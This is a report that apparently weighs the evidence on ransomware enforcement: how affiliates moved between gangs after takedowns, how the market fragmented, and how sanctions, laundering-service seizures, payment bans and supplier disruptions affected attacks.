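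Researchers can track an individual affiliate more closely through reused tools. In May 2024 a new gang, RansomHub, began giving its affiliates a program that disables security software. Affiliates needed a new copy of the ransomware for each victim but could reuse the same copy of this program. The security company ESET found one copy in attacks for RansomHub, BianLian and Medusa, and a second in attacks for BianLian and Play, which also shared two servers. ESET concluded with high confidence that one attacker had worked for all four gangs in the summer of 2024.

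The Medusa link is the weakest, because it depends mainly on one file, a program that needs a 64-character password. A stranger who found it could not have used it, but a friend of the affiliate could have. If ESET is right, this attacker could have lost any one of the four gangs and carried on with the others.

Similar habits and code are much weaker evidence. JUMPSEC (2024), a British security firm, linked Karakurt, Royal and Akira to Conti partly by their methods, and the payments later supported the link. But the attacker ESET described used a script from the Conti leaks, and anyone else who copied the leaked material would also look like a former Conti member. RansomHub's ransomware contained code from an older gang, Knight. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, treated RansomHub as Knight under a new name, while ESET described Knight as a former rival that sold its source code in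 February 2024.

The clearest sign that an affiliate has moved to another gang is a victim's data turning up there. The Record's *US agencies warn against ransomware group behind hundreds of attacks* recounts that the data stolen from Change Healthcare appeared on RansomHub's site in April 2024, after ALPHV's operators kept the ransom. The data must have come from the thief or from someone he had given or sold it to. Such cases are probably too few to show where most affiliates go. Gangs also copy names from each other's sites, so a repeated name without fresh data is weak evidence of a move.

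### From Hive to RansomHub

Duo's *Challenges Remain in Evaluating Ransomware Crackdowns* reports that Allan Liska, an analyst at Recorded Future, saw a "fairly significant" dip in reported attacks in the month after the January 2023 operation against Hive. Hive's affiliates soon began using LockBit's or ALPHV's ransomware, and attacks recovered. Recorded Future saw another big drop in January 2024, after the FBI's action against ALPHV. Liska warned that a dip may only mean that regrouped attackers have not yet opened a new leak site.

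RansomHub began recruiting affiliates while law enforcement was disrupting ALPHV and LockBit. Its first advertisement appeared on 2 February 2024, six weeks after the FBI put its notice on ALPHV's site, and it listed its first victim ten days before police announced the LockBit operation. It let affiliates keep 90% of each ransom and, unusually, collect the whole payment in their own wallets before paying the operator. This protected them from the kind of theft ALPHV committed a month after the advertisement. Newcomers could join through a recommendation, proof of past work for another gang or a refundable deposit.

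By April RansomHub was listing more victims than any other gang, excluding LockBit's fake entries. CISA and the FBI wrote in August, drawing partly on FBI investigations, that it had attracted high-profile affiliates from LockBit and ALPHV. This is better evidence than the rise in listings alone. But RansomHub's easy terms also let in researchers, who breached it in June 2024, and it then made every newcomer pay $5,000.

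### After RansomHub

RansomHub's sites went offline on 31 March 2025, and nobody has established why. Dark Reading's *Prolific RansomHub Operation Goes Dark* (2025) reports GuidePoint's finding that administrators had quarrelled with some affiliates and that others had begun moving their talks with victims to rival platforms. Coveware mentions reports tying RansomHub to Evil Corp, which is under sanctions, but could not say whether those ties contributed to the shutdown (*The organizational structure of ransomware threat actor groups is evolving*, 2025). DragonForce, a competitor, announced that RansomHub had "decided to move to our infrastructure", according to The Hacker News' *RansomHub Went Dark* (2025). Trend Micro's *Ransomware Spotlight* (2025) accepts that a takeover happened. DragonForce's announcement is weak evidence on its own, because the group later advertised a coalition with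 Qilin and LockBit, and Check Point Research found no evidence of joint operations among them.

RansomHub's closure, which had no known police action behind it, shows what affiliates do when an operator fails. Comparitech's count of claimed attacks fell from 713 in March to 479 in April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Fall in April Amid RansomHub Outage*. RansomHub had been listing about 75 victims a month, so its absence explains only about a third of the fall. Qilin's claimed attacks rose from 45 to 67 in the same month. Group-IB's *Ransomware debris* says only that RansomHub's people "might have migrated" to Qilin.

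The shift was larger by the third quarter. Check Point Research found that, between the first and third quarters, Qilin's average monthly victims rose from 36 to 75, INC's from 23 to 39 and Play's from 28 to 33, while DragonForce's roughly tripled to about 19. Together these four gained about 72 victims a month, almost exactly the number RansomHub had been listing. The match is partly coincidence, because three other established brands, 8Base, BianLian and Cactus, also closed or went quiet that year, and Play does not recruit openly. There is less evidence that Akira absorbed RansomHub's affiliates. Liska named Akira and Qilin as the closed groups that displaced affiliates could try to join, but Akira was already as large as RansomHub in Coveware's cases before the closure.

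The market as a whole did shrink for a while. Gangs named about 630 victims a month in the first quarter of 2025, excluding about 390 whom Cl0p listed in one burst. The monthly figure fell 15%, to about 535, in the second and third quarters, then rose to a record of about 805 in the fourth.

Some affiliates become operators themselves. Check Point Research traces The Gentlemen, which listed its first victims in September 2025, to an attacker called Hastalamuerte who had worked with Embargo, LockBit and Medusa before joining Qilin. He left Qilin over about $48,000 in unpaid commission. His new gang had a stock of about 14,700 hacked firewall devices, probably collected before the launch. By the third quarter of 2026 it had listed 339 victims, compared with Qilin's 366. A skilled affiliate with his own access to victims' networks can keep working after police seize the operator's servers.

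Rebranding works less well for people the police have named. Check Point Research identifies the operator of Devman, a smaller brand, as Tramp, who had run Black Basta under the name GG. Interpol put him on its wanted list in January 2026, and all three of Devman's leak sites were offline by early February. Devman claimed 82 victims in the last quarter of 2025 and 25 in the first quarter of 2026, 24 of them in January. The timing suggests that naming him hurt the brand, though he may have planned to drop it anyway.

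### More brands, smaller shares

The table uses Check Point Research's counts, with the latest taken from Davison's reporting. The last two columns are each quarter's victim count multiplied by the shares.

| Quarter | Active brands | Listed victims | Share of ten largest | Victims of ten largest | Victims of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 51 | 977 | 68% | 660 | 310 |
| Q3 2025 | 85 | 1,592 | 56% | 890 | 700 |
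| Q1 2026 | 71 | 2,122 | 71% | 1,510 | 610 |
| Q2 2026 | 91 | 2,139 | 58% | 1,230 | 910 |
| Q3 2026 | 117 | 2,830 | 49% | 1,390 | 1,440 |

The ten largest brands listed fewer victims in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first, so smaller brands account for the entire increase in listings to a record. Of the 117 brands active in the third quarter, 42 had never listed a victim before and nine had returned after at least one silent quarter. The other 66 were also active in the second quarter, so 25 of that quarter's 91 brands had gone silent. Brands outside the top ten listed about 13 victims each on average, so police would have to close about 27 of them to remove as many listings as Qilin produced.

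Fragmentation has reversed before. In May 2026 Check Point Research described a market that had "decisively" consolidated, but two quarters later the ten largest groups had their lowest share on record. Single events also distort that share. It was 71% in the first quarter of 2025 as well, but Cl0p's bulk listings accounted for about 17 of those percentage points.

Counts of ransomware brands vary by source. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* gives 93 active groups for a quarter in which the company later counted 91, while Black Kite counted 146 in June, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026). Techzine's *On Anti-Ransomware Day, some good news arrives for cyber defenders* points out that the number of people may have changed much less than the number of names. One attacker can use several brands, as the one ESET described did.

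Coveware's cases, which do not depend on leak sites, also became more scattered. The three largest categories made up 37% of its cases in the first quarter of 2025 and 17% in the third quarter of 2026. "Lone wolves", attackers who work for no brand, were one of the three in both quarters. Coveware first noticed many of them in the spring of 2024 and blamed affiliates' distrust of operators after LockBit and ALPHV. Their share has since fallen from 9% to 6%, so the move to working without a brand was a lasting jump in 2024 rather than a continuing rise. Some lone attackers may also have opened leak sites and been counted as new brands.

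### Does scattering the affiliates help?

The case for takedowns is that affiliates lose money and safety when they have to move. An operator that vanishes may owe them commission, and the replacement may not trust them. Liska says in The Record's *Ransomware gang takedowns causing explosion of new, smaller groups* that it has become "incredibly dangerous" to be a large group, because open recruitment lets police in. RansomHub expelled the attacker who brought it Change Healthcare's data within about a year of his arrival.

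Smaller brands should also find it harder to get paid. A gang that expects to last three months has less reason than a large operator to make its decryption tool work, because it has less future income to lose. One newcomer, Obscura, released ransomware that permanently destroys any file over a gigabyte, whether or not the victim pays. Coveware blames the loss of skilled developers for a general decline in decryption tools. Hunters International, reportedly Hive's successor, told its affiliates at the end of 2024 that the business had become "unpromising, low-converting, and extremely risky".

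Payments in 2026 only partly support this. The payment rate Coveware reported hit a record low in the second quarter, as the market was breaking up, but rose slightly in the third, when the ten largest groups had their smallest share. The median payment rose by 167% in the third quarter, to $400,000. An attacker who works alone also keeps the whole ransom. If he previously kept 80%, he earns as much as before even if his ransoms bring in 20% less, though he now has to do the operator's work himself.

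Scattered attackers are also harder to restrain. After Qilin's site listed Shamir Medical Center, an Israeli hospital, the Israeli researcher Erez Dassa contacted the group's administrators. They agreed that a link to terrorism could bring them trouble and took the listing down. A hospital attacked by a lone extortionist has no group administrator to appeal to. Large brands can be less restrained than they claim, though. LockBit said it had expelled the affiliate who attacked a children's hospital, but it kept him.

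Check Point Research concludes that takedowns cause only short interruptions, because they hit servers and administrators and leave the affiliates free. It compares about 420 listed victims a month in the middle of 2024 with 535 a year later. That comparison cannot show how many victims there would have been without the takedowns, and it is weak evidence on whether police caused the fragmentation. Malwarebytes, a security company, has counted about 50 new groups and 30 departures in each of the last three years, and credits available malware, experience and AI with making it easier to start a group. *Ransomware victim numbers flat as active groups hit record* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that leaked material from The Gentlemen showed that a small team had built one of the leading gangs.

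### What payment data can settle

Payment totals can show whether the whole trade is earning less, but they are a poor measure of one operation's effect. Chainalysis traced $290 million in ransoms to all gangs during the six months when the FBI was secretly inside Hive. Its model, based on the months before and after, predicted $501 million, and Chainalysis credited the infiltration with preventing at least $210 million in payments. But at its first-year rate, Hive would have collected only about $50 million in that time. Other gangs did not know about the infiltration and had no reason to change their behaviour. Unless Hive had quadrupled its income, most of the $210 million drop must have some other cause.

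Researchers could learn more by tracing individual affiliates. They could list every wallet that received an affiliate's share before a takedown and check six months later which ones had received money from another brand's victims. This would show how many affiliates moved, how long they went unpaid and whether they earned less afterwards.

The public data cannot support such a study of affiliates' moves in 2024 and 2025. Cable and colleagues have few payments after 2022, partly because the negotiator's wallets they relied on became inactive in 2023, soon after Gray and colleagues published their method. RansomHub's affiliates collected ransoms themselves and paid the operator later, so their payments may not show the immediate split that identifies an affiliate's share. The tracing companies hold newer records but do not publish the addresses.

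Even complete Bitcoin records would not show what happened to every affiliate. One who disappears from them may have given up crime, switched to Monero, or kept attacking victims, such as hospitals, that refuse to pay. Mixers hide other affiliates, and 42% of the addresses Cable and colleagues studied had sent money to a mixer.

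## Does closing exchanges and laundering services reduce ransomware?

Since 2021 police and sanctions authorities have closed or blacklisted a series of cash-out services, and ransomware gangs have so far found other ways to launder their money. There is better evidence that sanctions on the gangs themselves make victims less willing to pay. A few governments forbid some victims to pay, but those bans are too narrow to show whether they lead to fewer attacks.

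### From ransom to spendable money

Gangs move a ransom quickly because the address the victim paid is the first one investigators learn about. *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022), a study of 13,097 transfers made after ransom payments, found that ransomware-as-a-service gangs typically moved the money within minutes or hours, mostly in a single transfer. Where the researchers could identify the recipient, it was usually a mixer or an exchange under US sanctions. Attackers who worked alone and demanded small sums waited longer and relied more on ordinary exchanges.

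Individual gang members seem to take less care to hide their own pay. *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem* (Zola, Medina and Orduna, 2024) cites a study of 182 Bitcoin addresses belonging to 56 Conti members. Exchanges were involved in 71% of the transactions and mixers in only 8%.

Turning stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money eventually requires somebody to hand over cash or make a bank transfer. Large exchanges check their customers' identity, so launderers use accounts in the names of "money mules", people who lend or sell their identity. AudiA6, a laundering service that police closed in June 2026, took in stolen cryptocurrency and returned "cleaned" coins in about an hour. It relied on thousands of fraudulent accounts, and investigators found more than 6,000 identity records linked to them, according to a Europol statement republished as FDIC OIG's *Ransomware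 gangs cut off from EUR 336 million ‘AudiA6’ crypto laundering pipeline* (2026).

Other networks match criminals who have cash with criminals who have cryptocurrency. A drug gang in Britain may want to move its cash abroad, while a ransomware gang in Russia wants to spend its cryptocurrency. Couriers collect the drug money in Britain, the network pays the drug gang in cryptocurrency, and the ransomware gang receives cash elsewhere. The Record explains that this moves the value without moving the banknotes. Two Russian-run networks, TGR and Smart, worked this way until the National Crime Agency exposed them in December 2024. Their clients included Evil Corp and Conti, and a related network bought a bank in Kyrgyzstan, according to Computer Weekly.

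Few services can handle large sums. Between 600 and 760 services receive ransom money in any year, but the five largest took 42% to 57% of it each year from 2020 to 2025, according to TRM Labs' *International Operation Dismantles EUR 336 Million Ransomware Laundering Pipeline AudiA6* (2026). A gang with several million dollars to cash out needs a launderer who has that much clean money available, does not ask where the coins came from and will not steal them. Services that meet these conditions attract more customers, which gives them more money to pay out.

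TRM, which sells tracing software to police and exchanges, sees this concentration as an opportunity for enforcement. But the five largest services may change from year to year. Their share fell to 42% in 2023, after police had closed several services, and was back at 51% in 2025. If another service grows whenever police close one of the five, the trade stays concentrated without a chokepoint. To find a chokepoint, investigators would need to know how long gangs take to replace a lost service.

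### Three ways to interfere

Sanctions forbid people and companies from dealing with a service. Nobody can freeze a Bitcoin address from outside, so sanctions work only if exchanges, banks and customers obey them. A seizure closes the service, but it requires servers, web addresses or staff within reach of the police.

Investigators can recover an individual ransom only if they have the key that controls the coins or the help of a company holding them. In June 2021 the US Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin that Colonial Pipeline had paid DarkSide a month earlier. That is almost exactly 85%, which suggests that the department recovered the affiliate's share but not the operator's. *A Tale of Two Markets* concludes that police can seldom intercept a payment unless they are already involved when the victim makes it. Recovery therefore helps victims who call the police early,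 but it has returned too little to change what the gangs earn.

### Garantex

In April 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Garantex, a Russian exchange registered in Estonia in 2019, for handling more than $100 million linked to crime, including nearly $6 million from Conti. The exchange kept operating until authorities seized it three years later. By 2025 it had processed over $100 billion, according to TRM Labs' *Sanctioned Russian Exchange Grinex and Kyrgyzstani Exchange TokenSpot Hit* (2026). Elliptic, another tracing firm, estimated that more than $60 billion came after the sanctions, so Garantex did more business in the three years after them than in the three years before.

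TRM Labs' *Grinex Emerges as Likely Garantex Rebrand* reports that Garantex accounted for 82% of the cryptocurrency volume associated with sanctioned entities worldwide. That total includes every trade on a blacklisted exchange, so the 82% mainly reflects how large Garantex still was. The crime that the Treasury identified came to about a thousandth of the exchange's turnover. Most of the rest may have been ordinary Russian trade or crime that nobody had traced.

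The seizure worked because Garantex held customers' money in USDT, a stablecoin (a token tied to the value of a currency). Tether, which issues USDT, can block any holder's tokens. On 6 March 2025 it blocked about $28 million, and American, German and Finnish authorities took over the exchange's web address. The law firm Willkie (2025) puts the amount frozen at more than $26 million, probably the same money. Indian police then arrested a Garantex administrator, Aleksej Besciokov, who died in custody that August.

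But a replacement exchange, Grinex, had already registered in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024, and in January Garantex began moving money into A7A5, a ruble-pegged stablecoin issued by a Kyrgyz company. According to the tracing firm Global Ledger, Garantex moved about five billion of these tokens on 10 March, four days after the seizure. They were worth roughly $55 million, about twice what the authorities had frozen. Former customers received A7A5 equal to their blocked balances and could redeem it on Grinex. The authorities had used Tether's power to block tokens, and Garantex responded by moving to one that Tether did not control.

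Some customers moved to other exchanges. TRM Labs saw volumes rise that month at two rivals, ABCEX and Rapira. Researchers at the exiled Russian branch of Transparency International found two more parts of the Garantex network, according to ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* (2025). One, Exved, accepted the researchers within 30 minutes when they posed as a Hong Kong electronics exporter. The wallet address they received had taken money from a sanctioned Garantex wallet and had processed more than $112 million. The other, MKAN Coin, exchanged cryptocurrency for cash through the messaging service Telegram.

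The US Treasury sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, but the exchange kept trading until April 2026, when it suspended operations after somebody stole about $15 million of its customers' funds. Grinex blamed the intelligence services of "unfriendly states", a claim TRM Labs has not verified. TokenSpot, an exchange that TRM considers a front for Garantex, lost under $5,000 in the same attack and reopened the next day. According to The Hacker News (2026), another surviving route is Rapira, which had exchanged over $72 million directly with Grinex by Elliptic's count.

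Garantex's managers lost tens of millions of dollars in the seizure and one of them was arrested, but their business continued for 13 months under a new name, Grinex. These totals don't separate ransoms from other money, so we can't tell from them whether the ransomware gangs also moved to Grinex.

### When sanctions work

Sanctions did more damage to SUEX than to Garantex. In September 2021, SUEX became the first exchange the US Treasury blacklisted. The Treasury said SUEX had handled money from at least eight kinds of ransomware and over 40% of its known transactions involved criminals. SUEX traded through accounts at larger exchanges, which had good reason to obey American law, while Garantex's customers and banks were mostly in Russia and had no such reason.

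Tornado Cash, a mixer, was also vulnerable, even though it is a program on public blockchains with no operator who can switch it off. Each user who leaves a mixer makes it less effective at hiding the funds of those who remain. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, found that weekly activity fell by more than 90% on three blockchains within a month of the US sanctions of August 2022. Activity stayed low after the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

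*On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports that daily deposits fell by about 83% after the sanctions, but that 487 addresses still deposited $62.6 million over the next eight weeks. People laundering stolen money were presumably less worried about breaking sanctions than the users who left, so the fall in total use may exaggerate the effect on criminals.

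The broadest independent measurement is by Zola and colleagues, who followed the 43 people and companies whose Bitcoin addresses the Treasury had listed by February 2024. After the sanctions, 21 of them stopped receiving money at those addresses and 25 stopped sending it, so the researchers judged sanctions effective for about half. The sums fell much further. Those listed for cybercrime moved about $8.3 billion through their addresses before the sanctions and only $3 million afterwards. Some of the payments received after the sanctions may not show continued business, because anyone can send coins to a listed address without its owner's consent.

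The study would also count anyone who switched to a new address as deterred. US prosecutors accused Garantex of changing its working wallets every day. The fall from $8.3 billion to $3 million therefore shows that the listed addresses became almost useless, but not that their owners stopped.

### AudiA6 and SEVA

Police have seized many other services. In January 2023, French-led police closed the exchange Bitzlato and US agents arrested its founder in Miami. German police later shut 47 exchanges that asked for no identification (The Record, *Germany shuts down 47 cryptocurrency exchange services used by cybercriminals*). In April 2025 they seized more than €34 million from the exchange eXch, according to the Dutch fiscal investigators at FIOD (2025).

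In the June 2026 operation against AudiA6, police froze or seized less than €0.8 million in cryptocurrency, although the service was reported to have laundered €336 million. That comparison makes the operation look weaker than it was, because AudiA6 passed its customers' money on within an hour and so never held more than a small part of the total. A fairer benchmark is the operators' commission of 3% to 10%, which would have earned them between €10 million and €34 million. Police also arrested two alleged administrators in Georgia and seized more than 80 vehicles and several properties there.

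The €336 million also overstates the service's importance to ransomware gangs. According to The Hacker News (2026), US prosecutors said that about 393 of the 10,333 bitcoin paid into AudiA6 (4%) came directly from known criminal sources and that more came indirectly. TRM Labs traced $79 million from criminal sources, including $63 million from 20 ransomware groups, led by ALPHV ($9.1 million), Qilin ($7.1 million) and LockBit ($4.4 million). Ransoms totalled about $3 billion from 2023 to 2025 by Chainalysis's latest figures, so AudiA6 handled at most about 2% of them on TRM's count. The true share could be higher if gangs hid the source of their money before sending it.

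In December 2026 German police led an operation against SEVA, which had offered criminals cash, bank transfers and currency exchange since at least 2015. Its customers included Conti, Trickbot and Rhysida. *Police dismantle crypto laundering service used by Conti and Rhysida* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the authorities froze over €270 million. But *Serbia arrests two Russians suspected of running a crypto platform* (Meduza, 2026) and *U Beogradu uhapšena dvojica Rusa osumnjičena za pranje 272 miliona eura* (Federalna, 2026) cite German authorities as saying that €272 million was laundered through the platform. The amounts are so close that they are probably the same figure, described wrongly in one version.

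A freeze of €270 million would be about ten times the size of the one at Garantex and would probably have cost SEVA's clients a lot of money. As a total for laundering, €270 million seems low, since SEVA's Bitcoin wallets alone had handled more than $620 million, though it might cover only the cases that investigators can prove. Serbian police found about $21,900 in cryptocurrency and a little cash in the Belgrade flat where they arrested the two suspected operators, but the authorities may have frozen accounts elsewhere.

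SEVA's records may be the most useful thing the police took from it. They include account books that list criminal clients and 12 million chat messages. The AudiA6 case similarly grew from devices that Polish police seized from one suspect in September 2025. Even if gangs switch to another laundering service, police still have their names in the old one's records.

### New routes, slower cashing out and higher fees

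Ransomware gangs have changed how they launder money. TRM Labs found that the ransom money entering mixers fell from $152 million in 2021 to $48 million in 2024, and police closed the mixer ChipMixer during that period. The amount passing through bridges, which move value from one blockchain to another, more than doubled to $100 million in 2025. That growth made up for at least about half of the fall in mixers. Police can't simply shut bridges, because many people use them lawfully.

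Criminals may also be waiting longer to cash out. Chainalysis wrote in early 2025 that gangs were leaving unusually large sums in their own wallets, and attributed this to fear of the police. That is plausible, since the 47 German-hosted exchanges had closed a few months earlier. But the price of Bitcoin also rose steeply in late 2024, which gave everyone a reason to hold it.

If closures had made laundering scarce, fees should have risen. Mixers charged around 2.5%, according to *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017). The service AudiA6 charged 3% to 5.5% in 2021 and up to 10% by the time it closed. Fees may therefore have risen, but these figures come from different services, and AudiA6 may have charged its riskiest customers more. Even an increase from 3% to 10% would reduce what a criminal keeps by only about 7%. Total ransoms fell by more than a quarter in 2024, but mostly for other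 reasons.

Ransomware has not clearly fallen after the closures. Ransom payments set a record in 2023, the year police closed Bitzlato and ChipMixer. Claimed attacks fell by a third in the month after the Garantex seizure, but the ransomware gang RansomHub disappeared in the same weeks, which may explain the drop. Claimed attacks reached a record in the quarter after AudiA6 closed. The closures may have prevented some attacks, but gangs plainly still had other places to take their money.

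Ransomware gangs that lose their usual laundering service can look for another in a market that mostly serves other criminals. Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, $16.1 billion of it through Chinese-language networks, according to Chainalysis estimates in Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Ransoms amount to about 1% of the total, so launderers would stay in business without ransomware clients. Gangs might still depend on a few services, partly because Russian-speaking gangs may not find it easy to trust a Chinese-speaking launderer.

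### Sanctions that stop victims from paying

Sanctions on a gang also restrict its victims. The US Treasury has warned since 2020 that it can fine a company for paying a sanctioned person even if the company did not know who was behind the attack. The warning also covers insurers and the firms that negotiate and send the payment. The Treasury looks more favourably on victims who promptly report the attack to the police.

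Evil Corp's behaviour suggests that such sanctions hurt ransomware gangs. After the United States sanctioned the gang in December 2019, it repeatedly renamed its ransomware. In 2022 the security firm Mandiant concluded that attackers linked to the gang had begun using LockBit's software, probably to hide who they were. They would be unlikely to have given up their own ransomware, and a share of each ransom, if victims had still been willing to pay them. Conti's members also remembered the loss of payments in 2022 as a serious blow.

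The same history shows that attackers can escape sanctions by rebranding. A sanction applies to named people, and a victim bargaining with a new brand usually can't tell whether one of them is behind it. That uncertainty may deter cautious companies from paying anyone, but it also lets less cautious companies say they had no reason for suspicion.

### Banning payment

A payment ban would remove the need to know who the attacker is. Its supporters argue that paying may be sensible for a victim but finances attacks on others. If nobody could pay, gangs would have no reason to attack. A ban also helps organisations in negotiations, because they can truthfully say they are not allowed to pay.

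The argument depends on how many victims obey a ban on paying ransoms. Suppose a quarter of victims pay $400,000 each, so the average attack brings in $100,000. If four-fifths of would-be payers obeyed a ban, the average would fall to $20,000. Access to a company's network often costs only a few thousand dollars, so attacks could still be profitable. But attackers have limited time and would earn more from victims outside the ban. A partial ban might therefore protect the organisations it covers by sending attackers to others.

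Opponents of a ban on ransom payments expect many victims to pay in secret. Cable and colleagues note that payments are probably already underreported. A ban would give victims another reason to hide them, and investigators would lose the evidence they need to trace the money. A gang could also later threaten to report a victim that had paid illegally.

The other main objection is that some victims cannot recover without paying. A small company without working backups might close. Refusing to pay can also harm other people, as it did in Berlin. In 2024 the Qilin gang attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. Synnovis did not pay, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. But paying might not have restored its systems much faster, since decryption tools are slow and sometimes fail.

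In January 2025 Britain's Home Office proposed banning ransom payments by public bodies and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy and water companies. Central government departments were already barred from paying. Other victims would have to tell the government before paying, so that it could advise them and stop payments that would break sanctions. The Home Office also proposed a duty to report attacks. Nearly three-quarters of those who responded to the consultation supported the ban, and in July 2025 the government said it would go ahead. The respondents chose to take part, so their support is little evidence of whether the ban would work.

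North Carolina barred its public bodies from paying ransoms in 2021, and Florida followed in 2022. Florida's law did not stop RansomHub from attacking the state's health department in 2024 and publishing the stolen data. Attackers may not know or care whether a particular victim is allowed to pay.

North Carolina's ban on ransom payments by public bodies did not cover their private suppliers. In December 2024 a hacker stole pupils' records from PowerSchool, a private company whose software the state's schools used. PowerSchool paid the ransom, but in May 2025 somebody used the same data to extort school districts in North Carolina directly. The British plan will have the same gap unless the final law covers private suppliers such as Synnovis.

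We cannot tell from these cases how many attacks the bans prevented. Researchers would need to compare attacks on covered and uncovered organisations before and after a ban, using reports from both victims who paid and victims who refused. Britain's proposed reporting duty could supply those reports. Leak sites would not be a suitable source, because more British hospitals and councils would probably appear on them at first as they obeyed the ban and stopped paying.

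## Does acting against shared suppliers work better than acting against gangs?

Nobody has shown that acting against shared suppliers works better, although the reasoning for it is good. Affiliates can change operators, but many still buy access, malware and hosting from the same sellers. If police remove a seller, every gang that buys from it should suffer, including gangs the police know nothing about. Removing a seller should also disrupt attacks before they start, whereas seizing a leak site or freezing a ransom helps only after someone has broken in.

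The argument for acting against shared suppliers fails if gangs can quickly replace them. Suppose a gang gets into a third of its victims through one supplier and needs six weeks to find another. It loses two weeks' worth of attacks (⅓ × 6), or about 4% of a year's total. Gangs have mostly managed to replace their laundering services. The case for targeting malware sellers, signing services and hosts also needs evidence of how quickly gangs can replace them.

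### Malware delivery and stolen passwords

Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers under criminal control, and its operators sold access to the company and government networks they had infected. In early 2021 police seized its control servers in an operation coordinated by Europol. Microsoft, which helped with the operation, says in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* that this reduced Emotet's use as a gateway for ransomware, but gives no figure. Emotet returned before the end of the year.

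Police disrupted a similar network, Qakbot, in August 2023. Black Basta, one of its customers, needed months to find a substitute but kept attacking. Losing Qakbot may have slowed the gang in the autumn and made each attack more expensive, but within about four months it was naming victims at its usual rate. It listed 42 victims in the nine weeks from late December 2023, or about 20 a month, and had averaged about 19 a month since it first appeared in April 2022.

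Police then went after the replacements in Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024. *DOJ* (Greig, 2026) lists IcedID and Pikabot, both of which Black Basta had used, among the malware that earlier phases disrupted. It also lists Trickbot, although Microsoft had already disrupted it under a court order in October 2020. Black Basta faded the following winter, but its leader had grown tired of the brand before Endgame could have had much effect.

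One hint of a wider effect is that ransom payments fell by at least 19% between the first and second halves of 2024, and Endgame began just before the second half. But the timing fits the disappearance of LockBit and ALPHV about as well as the loss of these loaders, and payment totals cannot separate the two effects.

The next large target was Lumma, software that hundreds of criminals rented to steal passwords. It infected more than 394,000 Windows computers between March and May 2025. That May, Microsoft, police and other companies seized about 2,300 of its web addresses. Fewer ransomware victims than usual appeared on leak sites that summer, but the drop had started in April, before the seizures, when the RansomHub gang disappeared. Microsoft describes its action against Lumma as "ongoing" and has added Lumma to a programme that automatically removes new criminal addresses. This suggests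 that Lumma's operators have kept trying to rebuild.

The recovery time is clearer for StealC, another password stealer. Microsoft found that it ran on the same infrastructure as Amadey, a program that helps attackers get into computers. *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* reports that in June 2026 Microsoft treated both as one conspiracy under American racketeering law and disrupted more than 200 of their control servers. In November police dismantled another 102 servers tied to StealC. The service had therefore either rebuilt a substantial network within about five months or kept one that the first operation missed.

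One seizure achieves so little partly because malware infects new computers so quickly. Amadey and StealC infected more than 140,000 computers in the first two weeks of May 2026. When Microsoft announced the June operation, it had identified and freed 18,000. Unless the seizure stops new infections for a long time, the criminals can replace the lost computers within a few days.

In the November operation, the latest phase of Endgame, police in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Besides StealC, they targeted CastleRAT, which gives attackers remote control of a computer, and Gootloader, which spreads through fake legal documents on hacked websites. For Gootloader, they seized 14 servers and 218 domains and cleaned 681 infected sites.

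Gootloader is the only one of these suppliers for which officials have published a count of ransomware victims. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports at least 25,000 infected computers since 2018, at least 44 American ransomware victims and about $28.8 million in losses. That is five or six known victims a year, with average losses of about $650,000. Gangs claimed nearly 8,000 victims worldwide in 2025, so even the permanent loss of Gootloader would not visibly change the total. Gootloader probably led to more attacks than officials counted, since investigators often cannot tell how an attacker first got in, but the number would have to be many times higher to do so.

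The most lasting benefit of the November operation may come from the passwords police recovered. Investigators found credentials belonging to 6.4 million victims and are passing them to services such as Have I Been Pwned, where people can check whether criminals have their details. Seizing servers doesn't stop criminals from using stolen passwords they have already bought, but changing those passwords does. The old passwords remain useless even if the servers are rebuilt.

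No leak-site figures yet cover the months after November. Claimed ransomware attacks reached a record in the third quarter of 2026 despite the earlier phases of Endgame, which had begun more than two years before. Attacks might have risen further without the campaign. Prices for stolen passwords and network access would be a better test, because they should rise after a seizure if gangs are struggling to replace what they lost.

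### Code signing

Windows and many security programs place more trust in software that has a valid digital signature identifying its publisher. A group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest helped criminals get such signatures for malware, including ransomware, partly by abusing Microsoft's own signing service. In May 2026 Microsoft obtained a court order against the group, seized its online infrastructure and restricted the group's access to the signing service.

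In principle, code signing is a better chokepoint than malware or hosting. A criminal can rent a new server within hours, but a useful signature has to come from an issuer that Windows trusts, and an issuer can turn customers away without seizing anything. Criminals can still steal a software company's signing keys, or send out unsigned malware and accept that security programs will catch more of it. Microsoft's account includes no recovery time or estimate of prevented attacks. Claimed attacks reached a record in the following quarter, which suggests that any effect on ransomware was small, but many other changes also affected that quarter's figures.

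Another Microsoft case supports the idea that a supplier is more vulnerable when it depends on a legitimate company. Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam, created about 750 million fake Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals, including some who used them for extortion. After Microsoft seized its infrastructure in 2023, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%. Microsoft could measure the fall because every fake account has to pass through its systems. Microsoft does not say how many extortion cases this prevented or how long the fall lasted.

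### Hosting

In October 2026 the FBI seized the web address of Virtualine, one of the busiest bulletproof hosts. Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the criminal money that TRM Labs traced to such hosts that year, according to *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026). Its customers included the ransomware groups Qilin, The Gentlemen, INC and DragonForce.

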